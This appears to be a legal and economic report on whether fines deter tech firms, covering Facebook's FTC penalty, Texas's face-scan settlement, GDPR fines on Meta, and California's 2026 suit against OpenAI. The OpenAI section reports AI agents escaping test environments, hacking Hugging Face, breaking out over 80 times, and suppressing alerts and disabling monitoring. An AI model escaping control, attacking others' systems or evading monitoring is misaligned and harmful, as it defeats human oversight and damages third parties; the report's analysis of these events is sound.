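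Chopra did not publish an estimate of his own, so his claim that the gains exceeded $5 billion remains unproven. But he would be right if the violations accounted for just a tenth of Facebook's net profit from 2013 to 2018, or $5.6 billion of about $56 billion. The penalty looks weaker still under Becker's condition, because Facebook could not have been certain in 2012 that anyone would catch it. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside assessor, was reviewing its privacy practices while the alleged violations went on. If the chance of a $5 billion penalty was 50%, the violations would have paid off if they earned Facebook more than $2.5 billion, which is less than 5% of its profit in those years.

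The majority and Chopra were largely addressing different questions, since a penalty can be higher than any court would have ordered and still be too low to deter the company. Chopra argued that the FTC could have sued to make Facebook give up its gains in addition to paying a penalty. That was a real option in 2019, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use the legal route he had in mind to obtain money.

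Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, also considered the penalty too small and wanted the FTC to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She doubted that the settlement would have "a meaningful disciplining effect" on how the company treated data, as quoted in NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019). Both dissenters objected that the settlement released Facebook's executives from liability and set few limits on data collection. In return for the release, Facebook accepted a new privacy committee on its board, regular compliance certificates signed by Zuckerberg and closer outside monitoring. Chopra regarded most of this as paperwork. The majority replied that the FTC had no power to write privacy rules for Facebook and could get only what it might win in court or negotiate.

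Whether the settlement changed Facebook's behaviour is still in dispute. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of violating the new order too and proposed stricter terms. The FTC's *Facebook OTSC Hearing/Oral Argument* (2024) shows that the two sides were still arguing over preliminary legal questions in November 2024.

### The share price

MIT Technology Review noted that Facebook's shares rose when news of the fine leaked. The shares gained 1.8% on 12 July 2019, the day newspapers reported the vote, adding roughly $10 billion to the company's market value, twice the penalty. Critics took this as proof that the fine was too small.

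The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Share prices respond to the difference between the news and what investors already expected, and Facebook had told investors in April 2019 to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. By July they had probably factored most of it in. The July news added only that the penalty was at the top of that range and that the case was nearly over. The $5 billion was also only about 0.9% of Facebook's $585 billion market value, and the company's shares often moved by more than that on an ordinary day. Even a completely unexpected fine of that size would have been hard to detect in a single day's trading.

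The rise in Facebook's share price suggests that investors did not expect the settlement to force costly changes on the business. If they had thought Facebook would have to collect much less data, the expected loss of advertising revenue would have been far larger than the fine, and the shares should have fallen.

The share price cannot show whether the violations were profitable, because by 2019 the gains from them were already part of Facebook's value and the settlement did not take them away. One day's change in the share price also does not capture everything the scandal cost shareholders. In the roughly ten days after the first Cambridge Analytica reports in March 2018, the shares lost about 18%, or about $95 billion, partly because investors feared new regulation and a loss of users. For a while, the bad publicity had cost shareholders far more than the penalty would, though the shares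 recovered within a few months.

### Texas and the face scans

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act prohibits companies from capturing biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints or records of face geometry, for a commercial purpose without telling people and getting their consent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, which sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation but does not define "violation".

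Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued in February 2022 over Facebook's "tag suggestions", a feature that recognised faces in uploaded photos and proposed names for them. Facebook had run it for about a decade before shutting it down in late 2021. Texas argued that the company broke the law each time it captured a face without consent, and that it had done so billions of times, including with the faces of people who did not use Facebook. The state also claimed that Facebook had unlawfully disclosed the data, kept it too long, and violated the state's general consumer protection law.

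If Facebook had captured the faces of 20 million Texans, counting one violation per person at the full $25,000 would have put the maximum penalty at $500 billion. Counting each capture would have raised it into the tens of trillions. Texas and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024, shortly before the trial. They did not agree on a number of violations, and no court ruled on the state's method of counting. The settlement equals the full penalty for 56,000 violations, or $70 for each of 20 million people.

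The $1.4 billion settlement was about 1% of Meta's 2023 revenue of $134.9 billion and under 4% of its profit. Meta was also allowed to pay over five years, which lowered the real cost. With five equal yearly payments, the first due immediately, and a 10% discount rate, the settlement was worth about $1.17 billion on the day it was made.

Legislators can limit per-violation penalties when the totals grow too large, as Illinois did with its biometric law. The law lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan of an employee's fingerprint counted separately, in a case where White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The court suggested that the legislature clarify the law, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same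 company.

### Why AI laws have a smaller multiplier

The large totals depended on conduct that affected millions of people individually, so each user shown a misleading page or each Texan whose face was scanned could be counted as a separate violation. The frontier AI laws mainly penalise failures in a few documents and reports, which would naturally be counted as only a handful of violations. At $1 million per violation, a $5 billion penalty would require 5,000 violations, while the earlier example of a hidden incident produced six in each state.

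False statements are the closest parallel, since a court could in theory count each reader as a separate violation. But courts and agencies that counted this way also set a very low amount per violation. If 10,000 people read a false claim in a developer's transparency report, the penalty at the $5.56 per view that Facebook paid would be $55,600, far less than the $1 million a court could impose for a single violation. Matching Facebook's $5 billion at that rate would take 900 million readers, more than safety reports have.

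## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests its models. For nine months before the suit, OpenAI had faced public accusations of breaking SB 53, but Bonta based the case on two older, more general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the suit also seeks remedies that have no fixed cap and that SB 53's penalty clause does not offer.

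### The Midas Project's allegations

The accusations about SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate the dangers of its models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI had failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 penalises.

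OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safety report released with the model had clarified it. This defence has two weak points. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. It also could have amended the framework before releasing the model.

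Gallagher adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged in the same safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Her article presents the Midas Project's own findings, so it is not neutral, but she cites two outside readers, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who also thought the framework's wording was clear. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time.

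The second set of allegations came in September. In May OpenAI had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without giving a tier for any of them. OpenAI did publish evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project that policy has no assessment for loss of control.

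OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but neither statement explains what happened to the tiers. If OpenAI assigned them internally, its published reports may be deficient, because SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the risk assessments done under its framework. If OpenAI never assigned them, it broke the framework. The September allegations are therefore harder to answer than the February one, which depends on the meaning of a single passage.

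The penalties would still cost OpenAI very little. The maximum is $3 million if each release counts as one violation and $12 million if each missing tier does. OpenAI took in about $4.5 million an hour in the third quarter of 2026, so it would earn the larger sum in under three hours. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project could only publish its analysis.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

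In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is because the law defines losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody.

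The duty to follow the framework might still have applied. Soon after the incident, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest danger level in the Preparedness Framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, read the framework the same way and pointed out that it requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. On their reading, OpenAI may have broken its own rules by continuing to develop the models.

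On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the two proposed changes. The first would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which is almost exactly what happened at Hugging Face. The second would require them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls.

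The proposals would add expensive duties without changing the penalties. OpenAI said that its stronger security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A rival that skipped the same work would avoid that cost and those delays, and its penalty would still have the same cap.

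Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He added that the rules might be necessary anyway. The low cap weakens his point about the moat, at least for companies willing to break the law, because a small developer could also decide that paying the penalty was cheaper than complying.

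### The investigation

Other states were already considering laws that weren't specific to AI. In a letter dated 4 August, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve all material about the intrusion. Bonta later announced a formal investigation. At the end of September he served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents and answers, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

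The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI then disclosed. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling, claiming that it handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. The company maintains that it has shared information constructively.

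If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report each loss of control, the state would have had a list of incidents before any lawsuit, and a missing report would itself have been a violation. Without that requirement, the chance of a penalty, and therefore the deterrent effect, depends on what a company volunteers, what outsiders discover and what an attorney general can obtain by subpoena.

### The legal basis

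Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit that oversees it, the OpenAI Foundation. The suit also names 100 unidentified defendants, a common way to let plaintiffs add parties later. Head Topics' *California Attorney General Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* calls it the first suit by a state over the attacks.

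The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even without any intent to cheat. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Unlike SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law does not exempt false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

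A practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law, which the state can then use as the basis of its claim. SB 53 could be that other law, but it is unclear whether Bonta uses it. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and its introduction does not name SB 53. In the introduction, Bonta does accuse OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to SB 53's wording. News reports on the claims mention misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The claim about unauthorised access could rest on California's computer crime law instead.

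Using a breach of SB 53 to support an Unfair Competition claim would add little money. If Bonta proved one breach and used it only for that purpose, the maximum penalty would be $2,500 per defendant, though the claim would let him seek injunctions and disgorgement. He could also ask for SB 53's own penalty of up to $1 million, but the caption does not cite that clause.

The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing interferes with the rights of the community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and that the state weighs the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users against the social value of the tests. The claim may be difficult to prove because several of the best-known victims, including Hugging Face and Australian government websites,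 are outside California. The state will probably have to rely on disruption to Californian organisations or on the risk of future attacks.

### Penalties of $2,500

IBTimes UK and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) both report that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, the most the law allows. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. IBTimes UK adds that the state wants this sum from each defendant, so 200 violations would be enough if both OpenAI entities had to pay for every one.

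The total depends on how violations are counted, as it did in the Facebook cases. The last row of the table assumes a court finds that one million Californians received a misleading statement about safety, a number used only for illustration.

| Method of counting | Violations | Ceiling, one defendant | Ceiling, both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per loss of control that OpenAI reported | About 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
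| One per agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| One per Californian who received a misleading statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

If violations are counted by incident or by agent, OpenAI could pay the penalties from less than an hour's revenue. Only the deception claim could lead to billions of dollars in penalties. Bonta describes OpenAI's statements as misleading to both its customers and the public, so he can argue for counting violations by person, which is how the California Supreme Court counted them in the encyclopedia case.

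OpenAI has a good answer to that argument. The encyclopedia sellers spoke to each customer in person, while most ChatGPT users have probably never read anything about how OpenAI isolates its experimental models. The state would have a stronger case if it could find statements that OpenAI showed customers before they paid.

Judges must impose a penalty for proven violations, but they have wide discretion over the amount. The Unfair Competition Law requires them to consider, among other things, how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, and the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth. OpenAI's wealth could therefore lead a judge to set a penalty near the maximum of $2,500 per violation, but not above it. A turnover-based ceiling would rise as the company's revenue grew.

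### Abatement, injunction and disgorgement

The other remedies could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties. According to Engadget, the state wants an injunction requiring the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI has already said that such controls cause great cost and delay. If a court-ordered control delayed a product and reduced a quarter's revenue by 1%, OpenAI would lose about $100 million, equal to 40,000 maximum penalties under the Unfair Competition Law or 100 under SB 53.

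Under the Unfair Competition Law, intentionally violating an injunction carries a further penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A single violation lasting a year could therefore bring penalties of up to about $2.2 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the company would also be in contempt of court, and the state would no longer have to prove from scratch that OpenAI's testing was unfair or deceptive. The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook gave the agency a similar advantage.

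Abatement means removing the nuisance at the defendant's expense. California courts have ordered very large payments for it. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. An appeals court limited the order to older houses, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. That amount equals the maximum penalty for 122,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law.

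The comparison with lead paint is limited. The paint was on the walls of private homes, and contractors could estimate the price of removing it. The danger Bonta describes arises in OpenAI's testing, so a court would most likely order the company to fix its controls, much as an injunction would. He also complains that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. A fund to cover that cost could be enormous, but it would require a much broader reading of nuisance law, and some courts have rejected smaller extensions. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a legal product.

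In 2003 the California Supreme Court restricted disgorgement under the Unfair Competition Law, but since 2024 a state law has expressly allowed the attorney general to seek it. In principle, disgorgement comes closer than the other remedies to meeting Becker's condition, because it depends on the company's gain and has no fixed limit.

OpenAI's gain from its risky practices would be hard to measure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from those practices, but the company as a whole loses money, and customers never paid for the experimental models that escaped. The state could instead claim the money OpenAI saved by not securing its tests, or the revenue it earned by releasing later models sooner. The savings are easier to prove, but the earlier revenue may be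 worth much more. The state also seeks restitution of money that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, which would require connecting customers' payments to the misleading statements.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the July incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. No court has ruled on any of the claims. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

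Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI. But those incidents are a weak defence against a claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own testing. Pusateri's account of the new safeguards may help more, because courts grant injunctions and abatement to stop a continuing danger. Bonta replies that the danger has continued, alleging that OpenAI and outsiders have since identified further attacks. The Associated Press reports that he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

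The October disclosure may also matter under SB 53, because a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can be a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. If the agents' conduct met the law's definition and OpenAI missed the 15-day reporting deadline, the maximum penalty would be $1 million.

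## Meta's €1.2 billion fine and how GDPR fines are calculated

In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. This still appears to be the largest fine under the GDPR. It was the Irish regulator's largest in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), and Italy fined Meta a smaller amount, €805 million, that November. The Irish regulator treated almost three years of transfers as one infringement, and Meta's turnover determined the ceiling on the fine. Unlike the American authorities that pursued Facebook, the regulator did not have to count violations.

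### The two ceilings in Article 83

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two ceilings on fines, depending on which rule the company broke. The lower ceiling is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. It mostly applies to violations of organisational duties, such as securing data, keeping records and reporting data breaches. The upper ceiling is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to violations of the law's basic principles, people's rights over their data, the rules on transfers out of the EU, and regulators' orders.

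The percentage sets both ceilings once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. Below that, the maximum is the same fixed sum for every company, so a startup with €1 million in turnover could in theory be fined €20 million.

If a company breaks several rules through the same or linked uses of data, its total fine cannot exceed the ceiling for the most serious infringement. Separate conduct can bring separate fines, each with its own ceiling. In January 2023, for example, Ireland fined Meta €210 million over personalised advertising on Facebook and €180 million over the same practice on Instagram.

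Every fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 83 also lists factors that regulators must weigh, both in deciding whether to fine a company at all and in setting the amount. The main ones are:

- how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered;
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently;
- what it did to prevent or limit the damage;
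- whether it had broken the law before;
- how well it cooperated, and whether it reported the infringement itself;
- how sensitive the data was;
- anything else relevant, such as the money it gained or the losses it avoided.

The company's gain, which is central to Becker's condition, is therefore only one of many factors. Article 83 does not require the fine to exceed the gain, nor does it require the regulator to estimate how likely the company was to get caught.

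### From the ceiling to a fine

Two regulators could weigh the same factors and arrive at very different sums. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, tried to reduce such differences with a common method, the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). It has five steps. Suppose a company with €10 billion in turnover uses patients' medical records for advertising without their consent:

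1. The regulator identifies the conduct and decides whether it amounts to one infringement or several. Here there is one.
2. It sets a starting amount as a share of the ceiling, which is €400 million in this case. The share is up to 10% for an infringement of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high. The regulator rates this one as highly serious and picks 30%, or €120 million.
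3. It weighs the aggravating and mitigating factors. The company had broken similar rules before, so the regulator adds a quarter, which raises the fine to €150 million.
4. It checks that the fine is below the ceiling.
5. It asks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can still change it. It may multiply the fine to strengthen deterrence, or in exceptional cases reduce it for a company that cannot pay.

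The second step also includes an adjustment for turnover. Companies with turnover above €500 million get no reduction, because a percentage ceiling already reflects their size. For a smaller company with a turnover of €40 million, the regulator may reduce the starting amount to between 1.5% and 10% of the usual figure. If the regulator picked 30% of the €20 million ceiling, the starting amount would fall from €6 million to between €90,000 and €600,000, so in practice a startup of that size will owe a tiny fraction of the €20 million it could in theory owe.

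The method gives regulators a lot of discretion. CEDPO's *Summary of EDPB Draft Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines* (2022), by a federation of data protection associations, stresses that the calculation is not automatic. Two companies with the same turnover and the same rating of "high" could start from amounts that differ by a factor of five, and the guidelines attach no percentages to the aggravating factors. This makes the fines hard to predict and harder for a company to budget for as a cost of doing business.

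### Whose turnover counts, and whether fault matters

The EU's Court of Justice has settled two questions that the calculation depends on. In the first case, *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), Berlin's regulator had fined a large German property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. A Berlin court closed the proceedings because German law allowed a fine only if the authorities could trace the offence to a particular person, such as a manager.

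In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that condition. A regulator can fine a company directly, without naming a responsible individual or proving that the management knew. This matters most for very large companies, where hundreds of people may have contributed to a decision. But the Court also held that a company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise it was breaking the GDPR.

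The Court also confirmed that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, a concept it took from competition law. A parent company and a subsidiary it controls normally count as one undertaking.

*ILVA* (C-383/23) was a much smaller case about the same rule. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million Danish kroner (about €201,000), taking into account the turnover of ILVA's parent group. The trial court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed a fine of 100,000 kroner (about €13,400).

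In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the group's turnover sets the ceiling. The group's turnover was about €881 million, so the ceiling was about €35 million. If only ILVA's own turnover of about €241 million had counted, the ceiling would have been the fixed €20 million. Both ceilings are so far above the fine prosecutors wanted that the choice between them could not have affected it. More importantly, the Court held that when a court decides whether a fine below the ceiling would deter, it must also consider the group's economic capacity, because a fine large enough to deter a furniture chain might not deter the group that owns it.

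### Ireland's draft without a fine

According to TRT World's *Facebook parent Meta hit with record fine for shipping the user data*, the case against Meta began in 2013, when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, filed a complaint after Edward Snowden revealed that US security agencies could obtain Europeans' data from Facebook. In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an agreement that had allowed companies to send personal data to the US. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was a party to that case.

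Meta continued the transfers under standard contractual clauses, which are template contracts that oblige the recipient to protect the data but do not bind the US government. Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry in August 2020 and immediately told Meta its provisional view. Meta challenged the inquiry in court and lost in May 2021. The regulator concluded that neither the contracts nor Meta's additional safeguards made up for the weaker protection under US law.

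Ireland's regulator led the case because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. The lead regulator must show its draft decision to the other national regulators, and if it rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute. In July 2022 the Irish regulator circulated a draft that ordered Meta to suspend the transfers but imposed no fine. The Austrian, French, German and Spanish regulators agreed with the order and objected only to the lack of a fine, according to the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023).

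The Irish regulator gave three reasons against a fine. It thought a fine would add nothing meaningful to the deterrent effect of a suspension order, which threatened Meta with far greater losses. It also considered a fine disproportionate because Meta had acted in good faith while the law was unsettled. Finally, other European regulators had found similar transfers through Google Analytics unlawful without fining anyone, so fining Meta would be inconsistent.

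The objectors replied that an order to stop only enforces a duty the company already had. The German authorities warned that without fines, "many managers might decide to just continue the transfer until they get caught". In Becker's terms, the expected penalty for past conduct would then be zero.

Ireland's best argument was that Meta had acted in good faith. The 2020 judgment did not ban standard contractual clauses, and it suggested that companies might be able to rely on certain exceptions instead. Meta tried both the clauses and the exceptions. But Meta had known since August 2020 that its regulator provisionally considered the transfers unlawful, so its good faith became less convincing each month the transfers continued. The EDPB concluded that Meta had been at least highly negligent.

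Meta also argued that the EDPB had no power to make Ireland impose a fine, since the GDPR leaves such measures to the lead regulator. The EDPB (2023) disagreed, reasoning that the decision affected people across Europe, so the regulators had to seek agreement on the sanctions as well as the infringement.

Meta and the EDPB disagreed about how many people the transfers had affected. Facebook had more than 255 million users in the EU and neighbouring countries that apply the GDPR. Meta said that US surveillance requests had involved only about 0.00094% of accounts across all its services worldwide. If the same share applied to those European users, about 2,400 would have been affected. The EDPB counted all of them, because the US authorities could have requested any user's data. The count mattered less than in the American disputes over counting, because the number of people affected is only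 one factor in the seriousness of a GDPR infringement.

In April 2023 the EDPB ordered the Irish regulator to fine Meta. At the time, the EDPB was using draft guidelines that based the starting amount on the type of infringement, its seriousness and the company's turnover, as Otto Schmidt's *Calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2022) explains. Because the infringement was so serious, the regulator had to set the starting amount between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). The EDPB left the final sum to the regulator.

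### What the fine amounted to

In 2022, the financial year before the decision, Meta had revenue of $116.6 billion and net profit of $23.2 billion. At that year's average exchange rate of about $1.05 to the euro, its turnover was €110.7 billion. Unlawful transfers fall under the upper tier of GDPR fines, so the maximum fine was 4% of that turnover.

| Measure | Amount | €1.2 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
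| Lowest permitted starting amount (20% of the ceiling) | €0.89 billion | 135% |
| Ceiling (4% of turnover) | €4.43 billion | 27% |
| Net profit, 2022 | €22.0 billion | 5.4% |
| Turnover, 2022 | €110.7 billion | 1.1% |

The fine was therefore much closer to the bottom of the EDPB's range than to the top. At the May 2023 exchange rate, the ceiling would be slightly lower, but the fine would still be only 28% of it. The fine equalled about four days of Meta's revenue, or 20 days of its profit. Facebook's $5 billion penalty from the FTC was about 9% of its annual revenue, roughly eight times as large a share.

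The fine is harder to compare with what Meta gained. To stop the transfers in 2020, Meta would have had to rebuild its systems to keep European data in Europe or withdraw Facebook from the EU, and there is no public estimate of what rebuilding would have cost. Meta told investors in April 2023 that Facebook users in the EU brought in about 10% of its advertising revenue, which was roughly $11.4 billion a year at the 2022 level. Over the 34 months of unlawful transfers, that comes to about $32 billion. The $1.3 billion fine cancelled the gain only if the transfers were worth less than about 4% of that revenue to Meta.

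The ceiling also means that no single GDPR fine can take away all of a company's gain from an infringement if that gain exceeds 4% of its worldwide turnover. noyb, a privacy group founded by Schrems, discusses the January 2023 fines for personalised advertising in its *Letter on DPC Meta Fine* (2023). It argues that Meta's revenue from the unlawful use of data was several times the 4% maximum in any realistic scenario, so the regulator did not need an exact figure and should have imposed the full 4%. Revenue overstates Meta's gain, however, since Meta could have sold less-targeted advertising legally.

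Italy's €805 million fine on Meta shows how differently another regulator can weigh a case. The Facebook app had scanned photos and videos on Android phones to suggest posts, without asking users for specific consent. Holzhofer (2026) reports in *805 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Meta Platforms Ireland* that the Italian regulator applied a privacy rule on access to people's devices, which derives from an EU directive separate from the GDPR. That directive has no system of lead regulators, so neither Ireland nor the EDPB had a say. The regulator counted Meta's limited cooperation and an earlier decision against the company as aggravating factors. It gave Meta some credit for changing the feature, but considered the changes late and limited.

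Italy's €805 million fine was about 0.47% of Meta's global revenue, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy’s €805 million fine over user photos*. Italian law applies the GDPR's 4% ceiling to this rule, so the fine was about 12% of the maximum. As a share of turnover, it was less than half the transfer fine. But the feature affected only about 20 million people, so Meta would pay about €40 for each, compared with less than €5 for each European Facebook user in the transfer case. Meta called the Italian fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

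### The order to stop the transfers

The Irish decision gave Meta five months to suspend future transfers and six months to stop unlawfully processing, including storing, the data it had already sent to the US. The deadlines fell in October and November 2023. Meta had warned investors that it might have to stop offering its products in Europe if it had no legal basis for the transfers. Losing a year of Facebook's EU advertising revenue would have cost Meta nearly nine times as much as the fine.

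In July 2023, three months before the first deadline, the European Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the successor to the Privacy Shield. The US had promised to limit its surveillance of Europeans and had set up a special court to hear their complaints. American companies that join the framework can receive personal data from the EU without additional safeguards. Meta joined, and in September it began using the framework as the legal basis for its transfers. Facebook stayed online in Europe, and its users' data continued to go to the US.

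ISW Legal's *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine over EU–US data transfers* (2023) notes that the framework eased Meta's duty to bring its processing into compliance. The framework did not make the earlier transfers lawful, so the fine remained.

This outcome weakens Ireland's main argument against a fine. The Irish regulator had expected the suspension order to deter Meta by itself, but an agreement between governments removed most of the order's force within two months. Without the fine, Meta would have paid no penalty for almost three years of unlawful transfers. Meta also had some reason to expect the order to lose force, because the EU and the US had announced in March 2022 that they planned a new agreement, and a company that expects the law to change soon has less to fear from an order that covers only future conduct.

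Meta's new legal basis could still fail. Schrems said in 2023 that the Court of Justice might strike down this framework as well. In September 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. Latombe appealed. If the framework falls, Meta will again need another way to justify the transfers, and it will be harder for the company to claim that it did not foresee the problem.

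### The challenge in court

Meta is appealing against the regulator's decision in the Irish courts and has asked the General Court to annul the EDPB decision that required the fine. For years it was unclear whether a company could challenge an EDPB decision there, because the EDPB formally addresses its decisions to regulators.

In February 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, could challenge an EDPB decision on its privacy fine, overruling the General Court, which had refused to hear the case. Ireland had proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. The EDPB intervened in 2021, and the fine rose to €225 million, as UNN's *EU's top court allows WhatsApp to appeal multi-million privacy fines* reports. WhatsApp could sue because the EDPB's decision had changed its legal position and left the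 Irish regulator no discretion, according to The Business Times' *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge US$268 million Irish privacy fine*.

The same reasoning should apply to the transfer case, because the EDPB gave Ireland some choice about the amount but required it to impose a fine. The WhatsApp judgment did not decide whether the EDPB had calculated correctly, and the General Court must now consider that. At least ten other challenges to EDPB decisions, almost all concerning Meta, were pending there in March 2025, and many may have to wait for the WhatsApp ruling.

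Meta has more to gain in the transfer case than WhatsApp does in its own. If WhatsApp wins, its fine might fall to around the €30 million to €50 million that Ireland first proposed. If the General Court annuls the requirement to fine Meta for the transfers, Meta's fine could disappear entirely, because the Irish regulator never thought it was justified. Schrems thought in 2023 that Meta had "no real chance" of overturning the decision in substance. He was the original complainant and therefore not neutral, but none of the objecting regulators disputed the finding that Meta had broken the law, and Meta's best arguments concern the sanction.

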